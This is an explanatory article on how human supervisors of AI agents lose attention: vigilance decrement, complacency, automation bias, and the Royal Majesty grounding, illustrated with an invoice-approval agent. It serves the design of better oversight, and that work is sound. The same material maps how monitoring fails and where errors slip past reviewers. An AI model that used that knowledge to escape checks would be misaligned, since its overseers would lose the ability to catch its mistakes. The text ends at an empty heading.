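# Humanlike presentation and the attention of people who supervise AI agents

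## The supervisor's task and the terms used

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by acting on software, data or equipment, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. Human supervision means that a person, the supervisor, watches what the agent does or reviews its work, and can correct or stop it. Some firms present their agents to supervisors in human terms, with a first name, a face, a voice or a job title. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people sustain attention while watching for rare events, and they know a fair amount about how attention fails. Whether humanlike presentation makes it fail more often or sooner is a newer question.

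Accounts payable, the work of paying a company's bills, shows what supervising an agent involves. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined agent called Heath Ledger in the finance department of a mid-sized firm. When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the due date, looks for the matching purchase order, and drafts a short memo on any discrepancy, such as a price that differs from the order's. For routine invoices, it also recommends whether to approve, reject or hold. It can send the packet to the right budget owner or request a missing document on its own, but a human manager must sign off before any payment goes out.

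Real products work similarly. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that processes up to 100 emails a day and turns the attached invoices into drafts, which a person must approve before they enter the books. Microsoft warns that the agent's vendor matches and account classifications can be wrong, and tells users to review every draft. So the manager may have dozens of packets to review each day, and if the agent works well, nearly all of them will be correct.

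### Monitoring and intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate effort to reduce risk by monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed. Monitoring means looking at what the system does and checking it against other information. Intervening means correcting, overriding, pausing or stopping the system.

Monitoring an agent that handles invoices mostly means comparing documents. The University of Toledo's *Finance and Accounting* audit checklist includes checking whether the vendor, quantities, price and payment terms agree between the purchase order and the receiving report, which records the goods that arrived. A manager who reads only the agent's memo has made none of these comparisons. The memo is the agent's own account of the documents, so if the agent misread the amount, the memo will repeat the error.

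Intervention ranges from correcting an account code to rejecting the packet, holding the payment or halting the agent. Microsoft lets users stop a task at any point and lets administrators disable the agent for a whole company.

Each half can fail in several ways. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that information be available and that the supervisor detect it and interpret it correctly. The receiving report may be in a different computer system that the manager can't access. If the report is on the screen, the manager may still not notice that the firm ordered 100 chairs and received 10, or may notice but assume that the other 90 are on their way.

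A supervisor can intervene only if they are able to act and the action is feasible at that moment. Gaube and colleagues count authority and skill as parts of ability, along with willingness, which depends partly on whether the supervisor feels responsible. A manager may see that a payment looks wrong and leave it alone because they assume someone else checked the vendor. Feasibility depends on time and cost. Holding the payment might take a twenty-minute phone call and incur a late fee, with sixty packets still waiting.

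Giving an agent a face or a job title doesn't change the invoice or the stop button. If humanlike presentation weakens oversight, it probably does so by affecting what the manager bothers to look up, how they interpret a discrepancy, or whether they feel the decision is theirs. Voice is a partial exception, because a spoken summary that replaces a table also removes information.

### Vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias

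People often use these terms as if they meant the same thing. They describe different failures, and the invoice case keeps them apart:

- The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as time spent watching grows. The manager catches a duplicate invoice at nine in the morning and passes one just like it at noon.
- Complacency is monitoring an automated system less often than a stated standard requires, so that failures slip through or come to light late. Company rules require the manager to open the purchase order behind every invoice, and the manager opens one in five.
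- Automation bias is giving a system's advice more weight than the other available evidence warrants. The purchase order on the screen shows $4,000, the agent recommends paying $4,900, and the manager approves.

The vigilance decrement has the longest history. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace it to laboratory studies that Norman Mackworth published in 1948. People watched a clock-like dial for an occasional double step of the hand, and they were clearly worse at detecting it after the first half hour.

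Judging whether a supervisor is complacent requires a standard for how much checking is appropriate. Without one, we can't tell whether a manager who checks less after a thousand correct invoices has grown careless or has correctly learned that the agent is reliable. A manager who studies every new vendor but approves the monthly electricity bill without checking it may be close to the right standard, if new vendors are where the agent makes mistakes. Trust calibration is how well a person's reliance on a system matches where the system is right and where it is wrong.

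Each of these failures appears in the company's books only as a payment that should not have gone out. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know how long the manager had been working, which documents the manager opened, and what evidence was visible when the manager approved the payment. But many interfaces log little more than the approval.

Researchers also sort supervisors' mistakes by what the system did beforehand. An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system, as in the $4,900 payment. An omission error could arise with the agent Microsoft describes, which stops and asks for help when it cannot identify a vendor or classify a line. This feature is sensible, but a manager may come to rely on those requests to know when to check. If the agent then matches an invoice to the wrong vendor without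 registering any uncertainty, it sends no request, and the manager has no prompt to look.

EU law uses one of these terms, automation bias. The human oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of this bias. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside the regulated products that Annex I covers.

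### Humanlike presentation

Humanlike presentation means design features that make a system seem like a person. These include its name, voice, appearance (a photograph, drawn avatar or animated face) and conversational style, such as the use of "I", small talk, apologies and emoji. They also include the role label, which is the description of the agent that the supervisor receives, such as "tool", "teammate" or "employee". An agent can have some of these features without others, such as a name and a job title but no face.

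Unlike the others, the role label can come from the employer, without any change to the software. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, 23% of managers said that their organization already lists AI agents on organizational or workflow charts. A label can also change how the supervisor understands the job. "Teammate" suggests a shared task, and people often put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Whether this also happens when people share a task with software is a question for experiments.

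The effect of each of these features can depend on the others. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reviews experiments on cues of identity, language and nonverbal behavior in conversational agents. Nonverbal cues, which include typing indicators and emoticons, made an agent seem less human when they appeared alone and more human when they came with a name or a chatty style. Researchers who test features only as a package therefore cannot tell which one caused the effect. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight versions of an agent that differed in name, photograph and communication style. Style mattered most, but the choice of version accounted for under 2% of the variation in how human the participants found the agent. The rest came from other factors, including the participants themselves.

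That gap is the reason to separate what a designer adds from what a user attributes. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses "humanlikeness" for the design choices and "anthropomorphism" for the perception, and points out that either can occur without the other. People see a happy or sad face in the front of a car, for example. *AI Automatons* (2025) notes that fluent language alone can be enough to make people anthropomorphize an AI system.

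Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, studied both how a chatbot is presented and how humanlike people find it. In the first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with a chatbot whose instructions barred it from posing as human or claiming human traits. Almost 68% still rated it somewhat or completely humanlike. In the second, with 2,400 people in six countries, some participants used a version with a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and a warmer manner. Compared with the most machine-like version, this raised the humanlike rating by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but had no significant effect on how intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was. The humanlike rating rose in Brazil, Germany and the United States, while the researchers found no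 significant effect in Egypt, India or Japan.

A designer therefore controls the features but has only limited control over the attribution. Even if supervisors who see an agent as humanlike check it less, it does not follow that removing the avatar would make them check it more, since those supervisors may differ from the others in many ways. Only an experiment that varies the feature itself can settle that. Even then, the "plain" version will seem human to some users if it writes in fluent sentences.

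### Measures of attention

A common way to test a supervisor is with planted errors, which are mistakes the tester inserts into the work under review to see whether the supervisor catches them. Such a test gives several measures, described here in terms of invoices.

- The detection rate is the share of wrong invoices that the manager flags.
- A false alarm is a flag on a correct invoice, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct invoices that the manager flags.
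- Precision is the share of the manager's flags that fall on invoices that really are wrong.
- Recall is the share of wrong invoices that the manager flags, which makes it the detection rate under another name.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either of them is low.
- D-prime (written d′) is a measure of how well a person tells errors from correct work, and equals z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

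The detection rate is the most natural of these measures and the easiest to misread. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains why with signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. Each invoice gives the manager some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and the manager flags it if the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Detection can therefore fall for two different reasons. The manager may have become worse at telling good invoices from bad, an ability measured by d′, or may still tell them apart as well as before but have raised the criterion, letting doubtful cases go.

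Researchers can use false alarms to tell lost sensitivity from a stricter criterion. Detections fall in both cases, but false alarms rise when sensitivity drops and fall when the criterion becomes stricter. If the manager almost never flags a correct invoice to begin with, false alarms can't fall much further, and researchers can't tell which change occurred. Many classic vigilance experiments have this flaw.

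Partly for that reason, researchers have argued since 1963 about what the vigilance decrement consists of. Klein and Feltmate recount that a review of the 1970s experiments found that watchers consistently adopted a stricter criterion over time, and that lost sensitivity was less likely. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found lost sensitivity in most of them. The watcher may also have stopped looking at the display, which reduces both detections and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from the other explanations. The explanation matters when choosing a remedy. If a manager has become reluctant to query payments, a quicker way to raise a query might help, and a clearer display might do nothing.

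### A lower level or a faster decline

Humanlike presentation could harm attention in two ways. It could lower it from the first minute, or it could make it fall faster as the hours pass. Only the faster fall is decay. Invented detection rates show the difference:

| Interface | First hour | Fourth hour | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Humanlike, lower level | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
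| Humanlike, faster decline | 80% | 55% | 25 points |

A test in the first hour alone would find no problem with the interface in the bottom row, although by the fourth hour it is no better than the one in the middle row. A test in the fourth hour alone would find the two humanlike versions equally bad but would not show why. To show that humanlike presentation causes decay, a study has to measure both the plain and the humanlike interface at least twice and find a larger drop with the humanlike one. In the bottom row, the extra drop is 25 − 10 = 15 points. Shorter shifts might prevent some of that loss, but they would do little for the middle row, where the damage is present from the start of the shift.

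A single short session therefore cannot show that attention declines over a working day. How long a session must be to show a decline depends on the task. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a laboratory test in which images appear for 0.8 seconds each and people must pick out the few that stay for 1.12 seconds. Detection declines within three minutes. Reading invoices is slower and more varied, so the timing of any decline would probably be different.

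Attention may also decline over weeks. A manager whose agent has made no visible mistake for a month may check less in the first hour of day thirty than in the first hour of day one, and no single session, however long, would reveal this. Most experiments on presentation are poorly suited to studying such a decline. Wiles and colleagues, for example, had managers review five documents that differed only in whom or what the researchers named as the producer. Such a design can show that a label lowers the number of errors people catch, but not whether that number would keep falling.

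## How attention falls when automation works well

Supervisors also miss the mistakes of systems that have no face, name or voice. A designer who wants to know how many missed mistakes are due to a name like Heath Ledger has to subtract the ones supervisors would miss without it. If managers miss 40% of planted errors with the named agent, the name could account for all of those misses or none of them, depending on how many errors they miss with an unnamed agent and how many they miss when they do the work themselves.

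The most direct way to estimate the loss is to give the same faults to two groups, one with automation and one without:

loss = share of faults caught without automation − share caught when the automation gets them wrong

This calculation should include only the faults that the automation gets wrong, because when the automation is right, a supervisor who approves everything looks the same as one who checks everything. Experiments of this general kind have found anything from almost no loss to a difference of nearly 50 percentage points. Designers can learn the most from why the results vary so much.

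### Watching automation while doing other work

The best-known result comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people worked at a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while at the same time an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

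The researchers defined reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. It stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People with the variable routine caught 82% of its failures, while people with the constant one caught 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

This difference is large, but it isn't quite the loss defined above, because both groups had automation and so the 82% is not a baseline for people working unaided. The experiment compares automation that performs at a steady level with automation whose quality keeps changing. It doesn't isolate the effect of high reliability, because the constant condition included both the poor routine and the good one.

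The researchers also ran a version in which monitoring was the only task. People then caught nearly every failure, however reliable the routine was. So participants were able to see the failures, and they detected them poorly only when they had other things to do.

In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the automated task from the edge of the screen to the center, where the manual tasks had been. Monitoring was still poor when the automation's reliability stayed at 87.5%, and still better when it alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. This suggests that people weren't monitoring poorly just because they were looking at another part of the screen. The groups had only six people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is evidence against trying to fix the problem by putting the agent's output in the middle of the manager's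 screen.

Singh and colleagues also looked for a trade-off between the tasks and found none. This is slight evidence against the idea that manual work draws attention away from monitoring, because we might expect people who neglected the automated task to do better at the others. However, they may not have put the spare effort into the other tasks, and a sample of twelve could easily miss a modest trade-off.

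In both experiments the automation failed many times in a session, unlike most products on sale. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had people watch for a single failure in a 30-minute session. People were worse at catching it when they also had manual tasks to do, and when it came late in the session rather than early. The drop late in the session is an ordinary vigilance decrement, so a supervisor at the end of a busy session has two separate reasons to miss the failure.

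### A radar task with no loss in detection

Four years before the 82% and 33% result, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration, looked for the same problem and mostly failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 40 students watched a simulated radar display for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant constantly comparing numbers. They also had to spot altitude faults, which appeared as three Xs in place of the altitude and were easy to see.

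Half the students had an aid that displayed a message whenever it found two aircraft at the same altitude. It found 22 of the 24 pairs that occurred in the two hours, missing one in the first half hour and another near the end. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid would miss a few.

Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 pairs it missed, and students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. Everyone caught the early pair, while 15 of 20 aided students and 16 of 20 unaided students caught the late one.

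The aid slowed people down at first. Aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the early pair, against 14.1 seconds for unaided students. By the end, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the gap to widen over the session, but it narrowed because the unaided students got slower as they tired. The aided group's attention started at a lower level but did not decline faster.

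With 40 chances per group, and treating each as independent, this null result is compatible with a true loss of up to about 16 percentage points, but not with a loss of 49. The aid's reliability, 22 out of 24 or 92%, was close to the 87.5% of the steady routine that produced poor monitoring in the flight simulator, so high and steady reliability can't be enough on its own to produce a large loss.

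The most obvious difference is what else people had to do. The radar students had no aircraft to steer and no fuel to manage. Their other watching task, looking for Xs, moved their eyes across the altitude numbers they needed to spot a conflict. Other work may therefore do little harm if it makes the supervisor look at the same information. For example, having to enter the purchase order number by hand makes a manager look at the purchase order in a way that answering email between approvals does not.

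Thackray and Touchstone offered a different explanation. They had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and students in their experiments tend to take the role of controller seriously. Both explanations could be true, but the single-task result in the flight simulator supports the one about competing work, and later experiments showed that warnings often fail to protect people.

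### What people check before they accept a diagnosis

The radar and flight studies recorded whether people caught a failure, but they couldn't show what someone had looked at before missing one. AutoCAMS, a simulation that researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have used in many experiments, was built to show this.

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a space capsule, with subsystems for oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. The system runs itself until a fault occurs, such as a valve sticking open or a sensor failing. Then an alarm turns on, and the operator has to identify the cause and send the right repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the affected subsystem must be kept stable, either by hand or automatically. Meanwhile, the operator records the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicks on a "communication link" icon that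 appears about twice a minute.

The readings that would reveal the cause, such as tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, are hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then stays visible for ten seconds. The software logs every click. Each fault has a known pattern of symptoms, so researchers can work out in advance which readings an operator needs to confirm a diagnosis, usually two to four. They then compare that list with what the operator opened between the alarm and the repair order, which gives a checking score for each fault.

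Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used AutoCAMS in two experiments. The first had 56 engineering students, whom the researchers trained for a day and tested on their knowledge of the system. Fourteen then worked without help. The other 42 had one of three versions of an automated aid:

- One displayed a diagnosis and left the rest to the operator.
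- One displayed a diagnosis and a list of the actions to take.
- One displayed both and, once the operator confirmed, carried out the whole repair itself.

The version that carries out repairs is quite similar to an AI agent that prepares a payment and waits for approval. The repair system had no face or voice, so neither could have caused any effect it had on attention.

The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, over three 40-minute blocks, before getting the next one wrong.

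Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 people (93%) diagnosed the same fault correctly. Accuracy was therefore about 36 percentage points lower with an aid, at 57%. Six people accepted the wrong diagnosis with the first version of the aid, seven with the second and five with the third, and these differences weren't significant.

Before that failure, people with an aid had got almost 100% of their diagnoses right, compared with 91% for those without. A rough calculation suggests that the aid would raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than about one in five of its diagnoses were wrong. This assumes that people would keep accepting wrong diagnoses at the same rate, which is pessimistic, since they would soon learn that the aid can fail. So an aid can improve overall accuracy even when it greatly reduces people's attention. Whether a firm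 should accept that loss depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with all the errors the aid prevents.

Surprisingly, when the aid worked correctly, people opened 93.5% of the readings they needed, and this share didn't decline significantly over the three blocks. They did open fewer of the readings that were relevant but not needed to settle the diagnosis. People had mostly learned which readings they could skip, so counting clicks alone would give the misleading impression that their attention had fallen.

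People checked somewhat less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when a fault needed two readings, and 91.1% when it also required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. On those hardest faults, the group whose aid carried out the repairs skipped significantly more steps than the other groups. Most people in that group still opened the readings but left out the interventions. The group also sent repair orders sooner, after 20.9 seconds on average compared with about 28 seconds for the groups using the other two aids, though all three saw the same diagnosis on the screen.

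### Three ways to accept a wrong diagnosis

Although people checked more than nine-tenths of what they needed to, 18 of them (43%) accepted a wrong answer. Only seven of those 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but still sent the wrong repair order.

Manzey and colleagues found that people who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent the same time per reading as they had when the aid was right. The two groups' reading times hadn't differed before the failure, so the researchers couldn't have used them to predict who would miss the error.

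The second experiment tested whether participants had taken in the readings they opened. All 88 participants, again engineering students, used the aid that carried out repairs. At the end, the aid displayed a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown.

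Eleven people accepted the wrong diagnosis, and they had reached it in three ways:

- Six had not checked everything they needed.
- One had checked everything and could report the contradiction, but followed the aid regardless and gave no clear reason.
- Four had opened every necessary reading but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right. In fact it was much lower.

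The researchers call the last of these "looking but not seeing". Eleven people are too few to show how common each route is. People who have just confirmed a diagnosis may also remember the evidence as fitting it. Ordinary forgetting isn't a good explanation, though, because only four of the 77 people who caught the error failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

A log of opened documents isn't enough to judge an interface. In the first experiment, it would have shown 11 of the 18 people who went wrong as having done their checks. A popular safeguard is to make the manager open the purchase order before the "approve" button works. This would help people who skip checks, but not those who open the order and see what they expect.

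The second experiment also varied people's experience with the aid before the critical failure. Some had seen it get five faults right, and others had seen it get 20 right. Half of each group had also seen it fail once, at the start.

| Experience before the critical failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 |
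| 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single early failure cut wrong acceptances from nine in 44 to two in 44. It also raised the share of necessary checks that people in the longer sessions completed from 92.0% to 97.4%, and the difference lasted for the whole session. Trust dropped sharply after the failure, then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, while checking stayed high. A questionnaire about trust would have been a poor guide to who was still checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest letting operators experience such failures in training.

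A longer run of correct diagnoses didn't significantly increase wrong acceptances and, if anything, they became less common. Together with the steady checking scores, this suggests that most of the loss was present early rather than building up over the two hours. The researchers point out that such a short session can't show what happens over months.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the same experiment with the same 88 people, so the two papers count as one result. In two earlier AutoCAMS studies that Manzey and colleagues cite, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. These rates differ too much for any single percentage to represent how often people accept a reliable aid's errors.

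### An explanation based on attention

Researchers used to treat complacency and automation bias as separate problems, one of watching and one of deciding. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the studies of both and argued that they overlap, with attention as the common factor. A pilot who doesn't look at a gauge makes much the same mistake as an operator who accepts a diagnosis without opening the readings. The AutoCAMS results fit this argument well. In the second experiment, ten of the 11 wrong acceptances involved a missing or inattentive check, and in the other one the person weighed the evidence and still accepted the machine's diagnosis.

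In their model, how much attention the automation receives depends on the system, the person and the situation, especially on whether other tasks compete for it. These influences change with experience. Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops. Each time the automation is right, trust rises a little and the supervisor may put slightly less effort into checking. If nothing bad happens, the saved effort rewards checking less, so the supervisor checks less again. A visible failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one.

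In the first loop, a supervisor who skips a check and misses an error often never finds out. If the firm pays an invoice twice and nobody notices for a year, the manager spends that year assuming the payment was correct. The loop that should restore attention depends on somebody noticing the failures.

The 2010 review also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice doesn't cure it, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS evidence supports the claim about instructions, because 43% of people accepted the wrong diagnosis even after a plain warning. The claim about training looks too pessimistic, given the effect of one early failure.

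### The dispute over complacency

Some researchers think "complacency" explains nothing. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents and safety, and several colleagues have called it a folk model, an everyday notion that sounds like a scientific explanation. They object that the word replaces one vague label with another instead of breaking the behavior into measurable parts. They also argue that the explanation is almost impossible to prove wrong, because an investigator who knows that a crew missed something can always say the crew was complacent. Their third objection is that people apply the term far beyond the laboratory tasks where it began.

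This criticism is hard to answer when applied to accident reports, because investigators can't use complacency to explain an accident if the accident is their only evidence of complacency.

The charge is weaker against the experiments. AutoCAMS lets researchers measure parts of the behavior, such as which readings a person opened and for how long. The idea of complacency has also failed some tests. Thackray and Touchstone predicted complacency but found no loss in detection. Manzey and colleagues found that skipped checks explained only seven of 18 wrong acceptances, and had to look for another cause for the other 11.

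Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a narrower objection in 2000. A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show that a miss came from complacency, a researcher therefore has to work out the best rate of checking and then show that the person checked less often than that.

A simple version of the calculation shows what this involves. Let p be the chance that an invoice is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, L the money lost if nobody does, and c the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

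p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $3 of the manager's time and always reveals an error if there is one. For a routine bill with a 1% chance of a $200 error, the check saves $2 on average, so it is sensible to skip it. For a new vendor's bill with a 5% chance of a $2,000 error, the check saves $100 on average, and skipping it would be careless. The firm also loses money when a manager looks at a bill without noticing its errors, because d, the chance that a check reveals an error, is then close to zero and the check saves almost nothing.

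*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people whose automation had constant, high reliability had monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient. The conclusion depends on the penalties that the model assigns to looking and to missing something, and a firm with expensive errors would need different ones.

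Manzey and colleagues accepted much of Moray and Inagaki's point. They judged participants against a list of necessary readings that they had fixed before anyone used the simulator. That list defines a complete check, but an operator whose aid has been right 18 times in a row might reasonably decide that a complete check isn't worth the trouble. However, the researchers had told participants to check every diagnosis, so skipping a check broke a stated rule even if it saved effort. An employer can set a similar rule by writing down which invoices the manager must check and how, because without one, calling the manager complacent is mostly a way of blaming them afterward.

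### When to expect a large loss

The experiments use different comparisons, so their results are not interchangeable, but side by side they show how much the circumstances matter.

| Experiment | Comparison | Failures caught | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thackray and Touchstone | No aid, against an aid | 90% against 87.5% | 2.5 points |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Earlier failure, against none | 95% against 80% | 16 points |
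| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | No aid, against an aid | 93% against 57% | 36 points |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Variable reliability, against constant | 82% against 33% | 49 points |

Competing work is the best-supported predictor of a large loss of attention. In the flight simulator, the loss disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and there was almost no loss in the radar study, where people had little else to do. A lack of visible failures is the next best-supported predictor. People did worse when the automation performed at a steady level and when they had never seen it fail.

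Checks that take effort are also a risk, although the effect in AutoCAMS was modest and strongest for the aid that did the most. The evidence on how much the automation should do is mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which wrong information from an aircraft icing aid hurt pilots' decisions more when the aid also recommended what to do than when it only identified the icing. In AutoCAMS, however, the amount of help did not significantly affect how many people accepted a wrong diagnosis. Returning some of the work to the operator may help for other reasons, such as keeping manual skills in practice.

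The manager who approves invoices meets most of these conditions. They have other work, the agent is usually right, its mistakes may not surface for months, and checking an invoice properly requires opening documents in another system. On this evidence, the manager's attention is likely to fall substantially even if the agent is called "Invoice Tool 3" and has no avatar.

Unlike these aids, an AI agent can write a fluent memo to justify its answer. The memo could speed up checking by pointing to the exact line where two documents disagree, or make checking feel unnecessary by merely sounding thorough. Agents also change when the vendor updates the model, so what a supervisor learned over the past month may no longer apply. We can't work out the combined effect of these differences from the older experiments, so a firm would have to test its own agent with planted errors.

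A more accurate agent may not reduce the number of mistakes that go out if its supervisor becomes less attentive. The share of invoices that go out wrong is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the manager misses. Suppose an agent gets 4% of invoices wrong and the manager catches 80% of those errors, so 0.8% of all invoices go out wrong. If an update halves the error rate to 2%, but the manager relaxes and catches only 60% of the errors, the share that goes out wrong is still 0.8%.

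## What happens on long watches at sea

The students in the radar and AutoCAMS experiments worked for about two hours and risked nothing by missing a fault. Ships' officers watch reliable automation for four hours at a stretch, day after day, and a missed fault can wreck the ship. If high stakes were enough to keep people attentive, these officers should stay attentive throughout their watches.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* suggests they aren't enough. On the evening of June 10, 1995, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

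### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. At 12:52 p.m. the receiver's antenna cable began to lose its connection, and by 1:12 p.m. the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signal. The NTSB couldn't determine why, but the cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked.

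The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and compass heading. The estimate didn't allow for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship slowly west for the rest of the voyage. To signal the change, the receiver chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers did most of their work.

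Nothing changed on the console. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer hadn't programmed it to read that mark. As a safeguard, the autopilot also calculated its own dead-reckoned position and would sound a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 meters. But after the cable failed, both positions came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed almost exactly and the alarm never sounded.

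The officers had several other ways to discover the error:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| The GPS receiver's screen | The watch officers all said they hadn't seen "SOL" or "DR" |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | It worked, but the officers plotted the ship's position from the GPS |
| The depth alarm | It was set to 0 meters, as in harbor, instead of 3 meters |
| The buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer mistook another buoy for it on radar |
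| The next buoy in the lanes | The second officer didn't see it, but told the master he had |
| The lookouts | They reported unexpected lights and discolored water, and the second officer did nothing |

The depth alarm alone might have given 40 minutes' warning.

The error lasted about 33 and a half hours from the first loss of signal. The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours fits the time since the ship left the pier. The ship drifted about half a mile an hour on average. The navigator expected GPS and Loran-C to agree to within a mile even near Bermuda, so comparing the two should have raised suspicion within a few hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the ship must have been more than ten miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking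 the two systems.

The master required the officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart was bound to match the screen.

The chief officer was also unlucky. A buoy marking a wreck appeared on his radar at about the time, distance and bearing at which he expected the entrance buoy, and glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The second officer had less excuse. He testified that he reported the next buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track."

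### What an accident report can prove about complacency

The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It cited the 1993 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues to help explain why the officers monitored so badly, so the accident doesn't independently confirm the experiment's findings.

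Calling the officers complacent also requires a standard they failed to meet. The cruise line told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but didn't tell them how or require them to compare GPS with Loran-C, although using two independent sources was traditional good practice. The company did tell officers to call the master if a navigation mark failed to appear on time, and the second officer clearly broke that rule. But his mistake looks more like automation bias than complacency. He knew he hadn't seen the buoy, and the lookouts had told him about the lights, but he gave more weight to the electronic map.

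An accident report has no comparison group either. Other crews may have lost their GPS signal and noticed within the hour, and nobody would have written a report about them. So we can't learn from the grounding what share of such failures officers catch. It does show that experienced officers can miss a fault for more than a day, even with many lives at risk and several working checks available.

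The voyage also gives some evidence that tiredness was not why the officers missed the error. They worked four hours on and eight hours off, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. The error lasted through parts of nine watches, so a rested officer took over eight times without noticing it. If attention had worn down during each watch, an officer just starting one should have been more likely to notice it.

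The GPS had worked well for about three years, and the NTSB suggests that officers may have stopped seeing the need for a second source. But long experience with this receiver can't be the whole explanation, because the second officer, who said he didn't use Loran-C to verify the GPS, had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier. He had trained for three weeks with the navigator and the chief officer, and may have picked up their habits.

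The officers had also seen the GPS fail before. Buildings or the ship's structure sometimes disrupted the signal for a few minutes, which made the radar map jump and usually set off the alarm. In AutoCAMS, a single early failure made people much better at catching a later one. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers seem to have learned from earlier failures that GPS trouble came with an alarm. Showing supervisors a failure may therefore help them catch only failures that look similar.

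### Thirty minutes of passive monitoring

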